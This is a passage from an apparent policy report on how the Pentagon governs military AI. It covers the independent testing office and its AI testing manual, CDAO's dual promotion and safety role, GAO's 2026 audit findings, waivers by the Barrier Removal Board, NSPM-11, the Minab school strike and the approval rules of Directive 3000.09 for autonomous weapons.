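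Both are Democrats, but other critics shared their concern. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors government spending, found it "suspicious" that the Pentagon had cut the office before asking for far more money. He thought the president's planned Golden Dome missile defence system needed more scrutiny.

The smaller office has not become obviously lenient. It judged only 4 of 11 systems (36%) effective in fiscal 2025, compared with 89 of 167 (53%) over the previous nine years. This drop does not show that weapons got worse or testers stricter. If the rate had stayed at 53%, the office would still judge four or fewer of 11 systems effective about one year in five. Much of the testing also took place before the cuts.

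Congress responded in December 2025 by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, and to fund help from research centres. It also barred the Secretary from weakening seven testing programmes before October 2027. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary can waive that ban through the director, after sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days.

The same law gave the director a new duty to make operational testing support the objectives of the weapons-buying system. This could mean planning tests so that results arrive in time to be useful. But a Secretary who wants to field weapons quickly could also use it to press the director for easier tests.

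The Senate confirmed Amy Henninger as director that month in a 53–43 vote on a long list of nominees, according to Breaking Defense's *Senate confirms Coast Guard's new top admiral, other key DoD officials* (2025). Henninger, who has worked in AI and previously advised the testing office on software, took office in March 2026. She had promised senators "unvarnished assessments" in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, but wanted the office to adapt to software that changes after fielding.

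### Testing AI

The office's main rules for AI are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Testers must hide one set of test data from the developers so that a model cannot score well just by having been trained on the answers. They must test the system on unfamiliar examples and try to fool it, as an enemy would. They must also test operators and software together, since an accurate program can still do harm if its operators misunderstand it.

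Testing continues after fielding. Programme managers have to decide in advance what will trigger new tests, such as an update or a drop in performance. Testers should also support ways to return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems.

However, the manual mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples, such as software that recognises vehicles. It excludes generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The office planned to add them once testing methods matured. This was reasonable in 2024, but the Pentagon has since put generative AI on networks used by much of its workforce.

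The manual's definition of system safety mentions harm to users, equipment and other systems, but not to civilians. Accuracy tests can still protect civilians by showing how often a program mistakes them for combatants. The manual also requires testers to consider the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

The office would struggle to keep up with monthly updates to AI models. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon had cleared eight suppliers of advanced AI models for its most secret networks by May 2026. If each supplier released one new version a month, the office would face 96 versions a year. In fiscal 2025 it published evaluations of 28 systems of all kinds. Automated tests could handle many small updates, but experts would still have to design them and interpret surprising results. The office acknowledged in its annual report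 that the testing workforce needed more skill in software integration and data analysis to measure AI-enabled systems.

The office has published little about how particular AI systems perform. Its annual report for fiscal 2025 has no chapter on Maven or any generative AI system, although the office finished a study for Congress on testing whether AI systems can survive attacks. Yet Kane and Chaudhry report that American forces used Maven with Anthropic's Claude model to generate and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 Iran campaign.

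The director could give a system like Maven more attention by designating it a major programme. But delaying full production does little to control software, because the department can copy it to thousands of users without manufacturing anything. Testers need to check software before it reaches users and again when it changes.

### Which rules the Pentagon can waive

Hegseth's 2025 order shows why it matters whether a protection is written into law. He told the office to drop functions the law did not require but keep performing those it did. The director still has to report on major weapons because only Congress can remove that duty.

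The AI testing manual has weaker protection because it is a department rule. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, part of the January 2026 AI strategy, can waive testing and other requirements that are not in statute. The strategy also calls for the Pentagon to deploy new models within 30 days of their release.

Suppose the Army wants to install a new version of its target recognition software within that time, but building new hidden test data would take two months. The board could excuse the Army from using hidden data, unless a statute separately required it. If the software belonged to a major weapon not yet in full production, the board could not waive the director's report on that weapon, but excusing the Army from using hidden data could leave the director with less evidence for it.

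A statute also has gaps. The law already required the director to have "sufficient" staff before the 2025 cuts, but it gave no number, so Hegseth could argue that 45 people were enough. The services can also buy weapons through a faster route, known as the middle tier, which skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier projects, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid testing. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of such projects.

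Statutes change slowly, which is a disadvantage when testing methods are improving quickly. Congress could require independent tests of AI after major updates and leave the technical methods to the manual. The office could then improve its methods without giving the board power to waive the tests.

### Who can read the reports

On 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website, according to POGO, a group that investigates government waste and misconduct. Readers now need a Defense Department identity card to access the reports. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine them into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

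The risk is real, because facts that are harmless on their own can reveal a weakness when combined. But the Pentagon had already released these reports, so adversaries could have copied them, and POGO has put its own copies online. Removing the old reports therefore protects few secrets. Withholding new ones would protect more, but it would also keep the public from seeing whether the office still criticises weapons after the cuts.

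Warren and Norcross asked the Pentagon to restore the reports and resume publishing new ones. The office's own statute requires an unclassified report to Congress but does not mention a public website, though Defense News reports that the department is legally required to publish the reports online.

| Question | The testing office in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the safety head? | The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss the director after giving Congress reasons |
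| Who sets the budget? | Congress, but the Secretary makes the request and cut the staff in 2025 |
| Who holds the technical knowledge? | The services, contractors and a small expert staff with a legal right to the data |
| Can the body stop a weapon, or only advise? | It can refuse a test plan and full production must wait for its report, but it cannot forbid a purchase |
| Who sees its findings? | The Secretary, the services and Congress; the public has lost access to the official online collection |
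| Who can waive its rules? | Congress controls the statutory duties; the director can approve exceptions to the AI manual, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory rules |

The director's findings still reach Congress, which can refuse to fund a weapon that fails its tests. But members of Congress want weapons factories in their districts and may find it easier to ignore an unfavorable report that voters cannot read.

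## The Pentagon's AI office and its safety rules

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) both promotes AI and writes the department's rules for responsible AI. Pentagon leaders gave it both jobs when they set it up in 2022, and since 2025 they have put much more weight on speed. The staff who write the rules lack the legal protection given to the Pentagon's testing office, which is independent by law of the officials who buy weapons.

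### How one office came to hold both jobs

CDAO grew out of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon created in June 2018 to "develop, mature, and transition" AI into operational use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The center coordinated AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year. It began with tasks such as predicting equipment repairs, helping after disasters and making office work more efficient. Most of these uses posed little danger to outsiders, so it mattered less that an office meant to promote AI was in charge of them.

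In December 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of CDAO to succeed the center and report directly to her. In February 2022 she told it to lead the department's AI strategy and policy and, in the same list of duties, to "work to break down barriers to data and AI adoption". That year the department confirmed in its responsible AI plan that CDAO would also lead the work on AI ethics.

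Hicks put a limit on CDAO's power. Under the Department of Defense's *Memorandum on the Initial Operating Capability*, CDAO could request waivers of rules that affected its digital projects but could not grant them itself. The official in charge of each rule made the decision and had to reply by a deadline.

CDAO's November 2024 charter made the office's chief both the Secretary's adviser on adopting AI "to generate competitive advantage" and the senior official responsible for overseeing AI policy (Department of Defense, 2024).

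On 14 August 2025 Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, moved CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to "accelerate capability delivery". The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the armed forces would take the move to mean that AI was not a priority. Supporters expected it to speed up the work by bringing laboratories and troops closer together.

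Both sides were arguing about how fast the Pentagon would adopt AI, but the move also affected safety. It put another official between the Secretary and the people writing the responsible AI rules, and Feinberg had given that official the job of speeding up delivery.

Congress has reversed a similar arrangement before. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, once reported to the research and engineering chief too. Senior officials reportedly said this had "impeded its influence", and Congress ordered the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary. Doing the same for CDAO would give its safety staff a more direct line to the Secretary, but would strengthen the office's promotional work just as much.

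CDAO also lost technical knowledge during 2025. DefenseScoop reported that many senior leaders and technical staff had left, and by the fiscal 2026 budget the office no longer had a chief technology officer.

### Ethical principles and a 64-part plan

In February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI. People must use appropriate judgement and remain responsible for what AI does. Teams must take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias, and staff must understand how a system works and where its data came from. Each system must have well-defined uses and pass safety and effectiveness tests for those uses. People must be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

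These principles are too general to stop a particular system. Reliability, for example, becomes a safety limit only when someone decides how many mistakes a target recognition program may make, who will count them, and what happens if the program exceeds that number.

In May 2021, Hicks set six priorities for putting the principles into practice, and the 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. According to GAO, CDAO provides guidance, while the armed forces and defence agencies carry out the tasks with their own people and money. One of the first tasks completed was naming someone in each organisation to lead the work.

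In 2023 CDAO released an online toolkit to help teams assess their projects against the principles. ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Introduces Toolkit for AI Ethical Compliance* (2023) describes it as a key product of the plan. CDAO's policy branch also works with other agencies in "sandboxes", where they compare an AI use with existing policy to find gaps and safety problems.

There are good reasons to leave much of this to the armed forces. The Army knows better than a central office how tired soldiers will use a program at night. But a team can rush through an assessment and carry on unless someone outside the team has to approve the result.

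### What the auditors found in 2026

GAO examined how this was working between September 2024 and October 2026, at the request of a Senate committee. It published its findings on 14 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes many of them. GAO found that the Responsible AI Working Council, which had brought together officials from across the department since May 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

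Officials from four organisations told GAO that during this gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 plan. The Air Force was setting up its own oversight and struggled to learn what other organisations were doing. The council has met again since, but it still has no charter setting out who does what or how often it should meet.

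CDAO officials blamed the gap on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). A shortage of people seems a better explanation than promotion crowding out safety, because the risk effort was also safety work and the gap began before Hegseth took office in January 2025.

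A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist, but the division still had only three people in February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the other posts while the office was restructuring after its move under the research and engineering chief. That move, which was meant to speed up delivery, therefore helped to keep safety posts empty.

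In April 2026, almost four years after the Pentagon adopted its plan, 29 of the 64 tasks (45%) were unfinished. Those tasks may make up more or less than 45% of the work, because naming a responsible official is much easier than working out how to monitor a system in combat.

In the summer of 2025, GAO also surveyed ten organisations, including the department's five armed services, about one use of AI each. These uses included target recognition and software for seeing through camouflage, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Nine organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. But when GAO asked about the specific systems, four organisations said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's priorities for responsible AI. Four had not identified their system's operational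 risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs once it was in use.

Ten examples are too few to show how common these gaps are among the 378 uses the Pentagon had counted, and CDAO officials thought the true number was higher. Some of the systems may also have been at an early stage, before a team would have decided how to monitor them. Still, the survey shows that an organisation can formally have an oversight body and not know basic facts about how it will oversee a system.

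Some of the obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps said the responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where some of the most dangerous systems run. The Air Force said its suppliers did not reveal enough about their models' data and algorithms. More staff at CDAO could fix the first problem, but the second depends on what suppliers agree to disclose.

GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email but gave no completion date. Its earlier record gives some reason to doubt that it will follow through. In 2024 the department wrote a plan to correct weaknesses GAO had found in how it managed its AI workforce, but GAO still lists that recommendation as only partly addressed. GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's older recommendations.

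The two new recommendations would improve the existing arrangement, but they would leave CDAO with both jobs. A fully staffed division could give better advice but would still have no clear power to stop a system.

### The strategy of January 2026

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth put the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory rules, under the research and engineering chief, Emil Michael. In a speech, he called the board a "SWAT team" inside Michael's office, according to Air University. Michael also supervises CDAO and receives its monthly reports on how quickly projects are moving.

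Suppose CDAO wants to install a new model on a secret network, but a security office insists on a two-month review. Under the 2022 arrangement, CDAO could ask the security office for a waiver, and the office could refuse. Now the board, which belongs to an official whose task is to speed up delivery, can waive the review itself. The Navy's submarine safety programme, by contrast, does not let the manager who would suffer from a delay grant waivers.

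The board could still be useful. Some Pentagon rules date from a time when software arrived on discs every few years, and their owners may defend them out of habit. Someone needs the authority to remove such rules.

Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, pointed out to WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy fails to mention compensating controls, the extra precautions that replace a waived one. For instance, the board could let a team skip a test on condition that only fifty people use the system until the team completes the test. The strategy neither forbids nor requires such conditions. It also doesn't limit how long waivers last or require them to be published.

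Hegseth also set a target of deploying the newest models within 30 days of their release and made it a primary criterion for buying them. The Pentagon could still give a new model to office staff first and test it longer before using it in combat. A newer model may also be safer than the old one if it fixes known faults. But the strategy doesn't distinguish between office and combat uses, so it doesn't give a team building targeting software a longer deadline.

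The board's monthly meetings add to the pressure, because a team with 30 days to install a model will usually have only one meeting at which to ask for a waiver. The board may therefore be tempted to approve broad waivers before anyone knows how the next model behaves.

Other parts of the strategy reward speed. Hegseth set up seven priority projects, wanted the first users to try each one within six months, and told CDAO to rank a wider group of AI projects by "speed and impact". Military exercises that don't use AI meaningfully may lose funding. Anyone who refuses CDAO's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael.

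The strategy also treated "Responsible AI" more narrowly. Its section on the subject covers political bias in models and suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use, but does not mention testing or reliability. Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles, and in October GAO still described them as the basis of responsible AI. But the office that had spent four years turning them into rules now has to check that those rules do not conflict with an order to move faster.

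### Adoption and assurance in the president's memorandum

President Trump extended this approach to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set out four aims. Adoption means removing unnecessary barriers and getting the most advanced models to staff "without delay". Adaptation means adjusting commercial models to government work. Assurance means ensuring, through testing and other measures, that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Accountability means keeping its use lawful and holding commanders and agency heads responsible for that.

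The memorandum replaced one that President Biden signed in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The civil liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), thinks the new text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

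Trump did set deadlines for some assurance work. The Secretary had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks. The director of national intelligence also had to submit methods. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director would review them before any publication. Officials can classify these methods, so outsiders may never be able to check how demanding they are.

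This makes it possible to test the criticism that the memorandum put no office in charge of assurance.

| Assurance task | Who has it under the memorandum |
|---|---|
| Write a joint strategy for managing AI risk | The intelligence director, the Secretary and the NSA's director, with other departments |
| Write standard testing methods | The Secretary, through the NSA's director, and the intelligence director |
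| Review the methods | The president's science adviser and the national cyber director |
| Test a particular system | No named official |
| Stop a system that fails | No named official |
| Respond to an AI failure | No named official, although the memorandum defines "AI incident response" |

Trump named the officials who must write the methods and gave them a deadline, so the criticism is wrong about that part. It is right about using the methods, because the memorandum makes the whole "national security enterprise" responsible for assurance, including the Pentagon and all the intelligence agencies. If a system fails in combat, each of them can reasonably say that another should have tested it.

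Trump could argue that a new office might duplicate the work of the Pentagon's existing testers. But the independent testing office is much smaller since the 2025 cuts, and CDAO's responsible AI staff mainly give guidance. It is a little unfair to blame Trump for the lack of funding, because only Congress can provide it. However, he could have told departments to ask for it, and he made a proposed test range for national security AI depend on funds becoming available.

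Giving the NSA such a large role also has drawbacks. Its experts know how an enemy might steal a model or corrupt its data, but they have less reason to know how often a tired officer will accept a bad target recommendation. The memorandum's definition of incident response covers poor performance, lost data and attacks on a system, but does not mention harm to civilians.

Trump set stricter limits on another kind of waiver. He told agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, but let agency heads make exceptions. Each exception lasts a year at most and requires measures to reduce the risk, and agency heads must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. The Barrier Removal Board could follow the same rules without slowing down much, since a short written report takes far less time than the tests the board can waive.

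### The Pentagon's case for one office

The Pentagon's leaders base their case mainly on speed. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), he believes the department has used too little AI in the past. If he is right, a separate safety agency could worsen the problem by adding another approval to an already slow process. An opponent that updates its drones every week might then gain an advantage that leads to American deaths.

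This argument is strongest when people already know how to make a system safe and only paperwork is delaying it. It's weaker when nobody yet knows whether the system works, because installing a faulty program sooner exposes the forces to its faults for longer.

Supporters of a single office also have a case for concentrating expertise. Cameron Stanley, who became CDAO's chief in January 2026, described the department's earlier approach to AI as "piecemeal" in a speech reported by GovConWire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026). The audit supports part of his argument, because the Air Force and the Joint Staff had more trouble when the central council stopped meeting. A single office can spread a good test from one service to another, and the Pentagon would struggle to find enough experts for two offices. But the safety experts could share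 their knowledge from a separate office with its own budget. They would need access to the same systems and data as the promoters, and Hegseth's strategy already shows how to provide it by giving CDAO the authority to release almost any departmental data to cleared staff with a valid purpose.

The last argument is that a commander is responsible for both winning a battle and protecting civilians during it, so an official who is responsible for neither should not decide which tools the commander may use. Trump wrote in the memorandum that public trust in the military rests on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability". The argument has some merit, because outside reviewers who could withdraw a missile defence system in the middle of an attack might do great harm.

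However, a commander can only answer for risks that someone has found and explained. If the Air Force cannot see how its suppliers' models work, an officer using one in the field has even less chance of judging it. Holding that officer responsible afterwards may be fair if the officer ignored a warning, but it doesn't ensure that anyone gives one. Submarine captains command their boats, but other people decide how deep each boat can safely dive. An AI technical authority could similarly set the conditions for using a system before a battle and leave the commander to act within them.

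### The Minab school strike

In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Nobody has publicly established what part AI played in the strike. Palantir, whose version of Maven the forces used in the campaign, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

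The possible causes need different fixes. If an old record still listed the school as a military building, a human analyst using that record could have made the same mistake, and the forces would need better records. If newer images showed a school but officers had too many targets to check, they would need more time or fewer targets. If a program used an old record instead of a newer one, it would need a technical fix. More than one of these may have gone wrong.

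To tell them apart, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, which images it used, what warnings people raised and how long each officer spent on the decision. They would also need the exact version of the model, because its replacement might give a different answer. A department that installs new models every month has to keep the old ones and their records, or it will lose that evidence.

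The Pentagon has the secret records and military expertise to investigate, but it is investigating its own decision. Its inquiry could find that officials pushed the forces to use AI too quickly, or that a test they had skipped would have caught a fault. Those responsible might include some of the department's most senior leaders. President Carter avoided this problem after Three Mile Island by appointing outsiders to investigate, and they criticised the nuclear regulator as well as the company. Outsiders can also use secret records if the government gives them security clearances and access.

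### How far the comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission holds

Like the Pentagon's leaders now, officials at the Atomic Energy Commission thought they were in a race and accepted some risk to avoid delay, as they did with the Detroit reactor.

| Question | The Atomic Energy Commission, 1961 to 1974 | The Pentagon's AI office, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the safety head? | The commissioners, who also promoted nuclear power | Pentagon leaders, who put the same official in charge of AI adoption and responsible AI policy |
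| Who sets the budget? | The commissioners, with money from Congress | The Pentagon, with money from Congress |
| Who holds the technical knowledge? | The companies, the regulatory staff and the Commission's laboratories | Mostly suppliers and project teams in the armed forces |
| Can the body stop a system, or only advise? | The Commission could refuse a licence | The responsible AI staff mainly guide; other officials decide what to use |
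| Who sees its findings? | The public saw the advisers' reports on reactors, but the Commission could hold back research | Mainly the Pentagon; Congress and the public learn some of it from audits |
| Who can waive its rules? | The commissioners | The Barrier Removal Board, if no statute requires the rule |

The Pentagon's safety staff are weaker than the Commission's were in several of these respects. In 1961 the Commission stopped having its director of regulation report to a manager with promotional duties, but in 2025 the Pentagon placed its responsible AI staff under such a manager. The Commission's regulators also had a far larger staff and a formal step at which they could object to a reactor.

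But the Pentagon buys and uses AI rather than licensing an industry. The Commission judged reactors that private companies wanted to build, and its decisions could determine whether those companies succeeded or failed. An AI program that fails in battle can kill the Pentagon's own troops, so the Pentagon has a stronger interest in reliability than the Commission had in any one power plant. It can also reject a product without holding a hearing or defending the decision in court. In this respect CDAO is closer to the Department of Energy's weapons plants, which operated under their owner's safety rules.

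The Pentagon's role as a user of AI also changes who can object. Trade unions near Detroit could take the Commission to the Supreme Court, but a family in another country has little chance of going to an American court to challenge the choice of a target.

The comparison also fails because an AI model is much cheaper to replace than a half-built reactor. Justice Douglas warned in the Detroit case that a company that had already put millions into a reactor would have a strong argument for a licence. The lower cost of replacing a model should make it easier for the Pentagon to admit that one is unsafe. That advantage will shrink if commanders reorganise their staffs around AI and no longer have enough people to do the work without it.

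CDAO's Responsible AI Division is tiny and issues no licences, so Congress could not create a separate regulator for military AI simply by splitting the division off, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff in 1974. Congress would first have to decide which systems need approval.

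## Approval of autonomous weapons by several Pentagon offices

The Pentagon already requires special approval for one kind of military AI, autonomous weapons, and its own officials give that approval rather than a separate regulator. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials with different jobs must agree before one of the armed services develops an autonomous weapon, and three must agree again before troops use it.

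Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. President Trump ordered another update by 3 September 2026, but it is unclear whether Hegseth has issued one, so parts of the 2023 procedure may be out of date.

### Which weapons need approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch it and call off an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen.

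Suppose the Army wants a drone that destroys rocket launchers. If a soldier marks one launcher, or one convoy of them, and the drone finds its own way there, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the soldier sets it to attack any launcher of a certain model within ten miles, it is autonomous, because the soldier has chosen a type of target rather than a particular launcher or group. A drone that can work both ways needs approval.

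The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming

Under the last three exemptions, weapons may select only equipment as targets, so an autonomous weapon that selects people to attack always needs a review. The second exemption covers weapons like the Phalanx guns that shoot down missiles approaching Navy ships. But an aircraft is equipment even when it has a crew, so an exempt weapon can still kill people by mistake.

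The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or systems that are not weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the 2023 revision, said other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

Targeting software is also largely exempt from senior review. A weapon remains semi-autonomous even if software finds, identifies and ranks possible targets, as long as an operator makes the final choice. Maven could therefore generate and rank targets in Iran without counting as an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. A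 wider definition would cover the software that now influences the most attacks, but three of the Pentagon's busiest officials could not review every monthly update.

### Two rounds of approval

The first round comes before "formal development", which begins after the early design work. The second comes before the weapon enters operational use.

| | Before development | Before use |
|---|---|---|
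| Who must approve | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and tactics allow this |
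| Control of attacks | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or stops or asks the operator | Operators can understand the weapon, see its status and switch it off |
| Failures | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | The developers have plans for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
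| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

In the first round, the officials must also check that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The second round covers these risks less directly, through the law of war and tests for unintended attacks. The directive still covers risks to civilians more fully than the testing office's AI manual, whose definition of safety leaves civilians out.

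These checks involve a good deal of discretion because the directive does not specify how much human judgement is appropriate. It calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims, but gives no number. This flexibility is useful because a missile interceptor and a drone hunting vehicles in a town need different limits. But it also means the limit for a particular weapon depends heavily on who judges it.

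Money already spent on a weapon makes it harder to refuse in the second round of approval, as with the Atomic Energy Commission's two-step reactor approvals. The Pentagon can reduce this problem by asking for demanding tests early.

A working group prepares the evidence for the officials and tells the services, when they ask, whether a weapon needs review. Its members come from the Joint Staff, the Pentagon's lawyers, the testing office, CDAO and the offices that sign approvals. Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group's job was to "put the paper package together", while senior officials still made the decision.

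A service must repeat both rounds if it changes an approved weapon so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Such changes include new algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings. For instance, approval for a drone that attacks radar stations in a desert would not cover a version that attacks trucks in a city. A small software update is harder to classify. Human Rights Watch (2023) said the Pentagon should clarify who decides whether a weapon needs review.

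The directive closes one gap in the Pentagon's other testing rules. It requires realistic tests of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the service buys it, and it counts prototypes that troops use in operations as fielded. A service therefore cannot avoid the review by using the faster middle-tier buying route.

### Legal review and waivers

Each service must also arrange a legal review when it buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, even if the weapon is exempt from senior review. Lawyers check whether the weapon complies with American and international law, especially the law of war, which forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. The Pentagon's general counsel helps coordinate the legal review when a weapon needs senior approval.

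A legal review cannot replace a safety limit, because a drone can be lawful in principle and still confuse ambulances with troop carriers in heavy rain. The service that wants the weapon also arranges its legal review, though the lawyers' professional duties may make them more independent than a programme manager.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any one of the officials who sign off in that review can request the waiver. If the acquisition chief wanted to field a drone and the policy chief refused, the acquisition chief could ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver. The service would still need a legal review under separate rules.

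Some power to waive senior review for urgent need is reasonable, because troops facing a new kind of attack may need a new defence within days. But the directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the Deputy Secretary to publish it. The Barrier Removal Board may also be able to excuse a weapon from senior review, because the directive is not a statute.

### The update due in September 2026

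In NSPM-11, a memorandum of June 2026, Trump told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum does not specify which tests or signatures should change. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, in line with its wider policy of removing unnecessary barriers.

A yearly review could keep the rules up to date. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that an AI policy could be outdated within six months. But a yearly review also gives officials who want faster adoption a regular opportunity to weaken the weapons approval process.

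Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what Hegseth was considering. Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress should protect the human role by law.

A Pentagon official defended the existing policy to NOTUS, saying that a human operator had "always been in the loop" under the directive. The 2023 text does not require this. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the earlier version did not require a human in the loop either, and it did not ban autonomous weapons. Someone must decide to switch on an autonomous weapon and set its limits, but the weapon can then choose its targets on its own. The official may have meant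 that earlier decision, in which case the phrase makes the policy sound stricter than it is.

The most important things to compare between the 2023 directive and any new version are who signs, who can waive the review and whether the phrase on human judgement changes. It also matters whether the Pentagon publishes the new version. The 2023 text was public, but the Pentagon keeps the individual reviews secret, so outsiders would have very little to check if the new text were secret too.

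### What outsiders know about the reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after Carter issued the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) cites that answer and reports that officials later stopped giving one. In August 2023 a senior official said that the department had started using the revised process but that the details were classified. A spokesperson refused to discuss any particular weapon and gave no reason.

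In June 2026, the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore do not know how many weapons officials have reviewed or whether they have ever refused one.

The lack of reviews before 2019 could mean that the directive worked, because the services avoided building weapons that would need approval. It could also mean that the exemptions covered everything they wanted, or that they found the procedure too confusing to start. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) gave some support to the last explanation. They thought the 2023 revision had made a vague process clear enough for developers to follow, without adding major new limits. That made the review more useful to promoters of military AI as well as to people worried about safety.

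The Pentagon has good reason to hide how a weapon recognises targets, since an enemy could use that information to fool the weapon. But the Pentagon could publish the number of weapons approved, refused and sent back for more tests each year. Those totals would reveal very little about any one weapon but would help outsiders judge how strict the reviewers are.

### Whether the signatories are promoters

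Two of the four officials who sign are promoters. The acquisition chief's job is to buy weapons, and the research and engineering chief, Emil Michael, supervises both CDAO and the Barrier Removal Board. The directive also requires Michael's office to assess the risk of failure during early tests, so it too has a dual mandate.

All three officials must agree, so a promoter on the panel cannot outvote the others. The protection therefore depends on the policy chief and the vice chairman, whose main task is not getting weapons bought. The policy chief has reason to consider allies and the law, and the vice chairman has reason to consider the troops who will rely on the weapon. But the policy chief works for the Secretary, and the vice chairman belongs to a military that wants better weapons. Safety is not the main job of any of the three. The testing director, whose job comes closest, has a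 representative in the working group but no vote.

Adding signatures also does little if everyone reads the same incomplete evidence. Suppose a weapon has a serious fault, and each official has a 60% chance of spotting it if the tests have revealed it. If they judge independently, the chance that all three miss it is

0.4³ = 6.4%.

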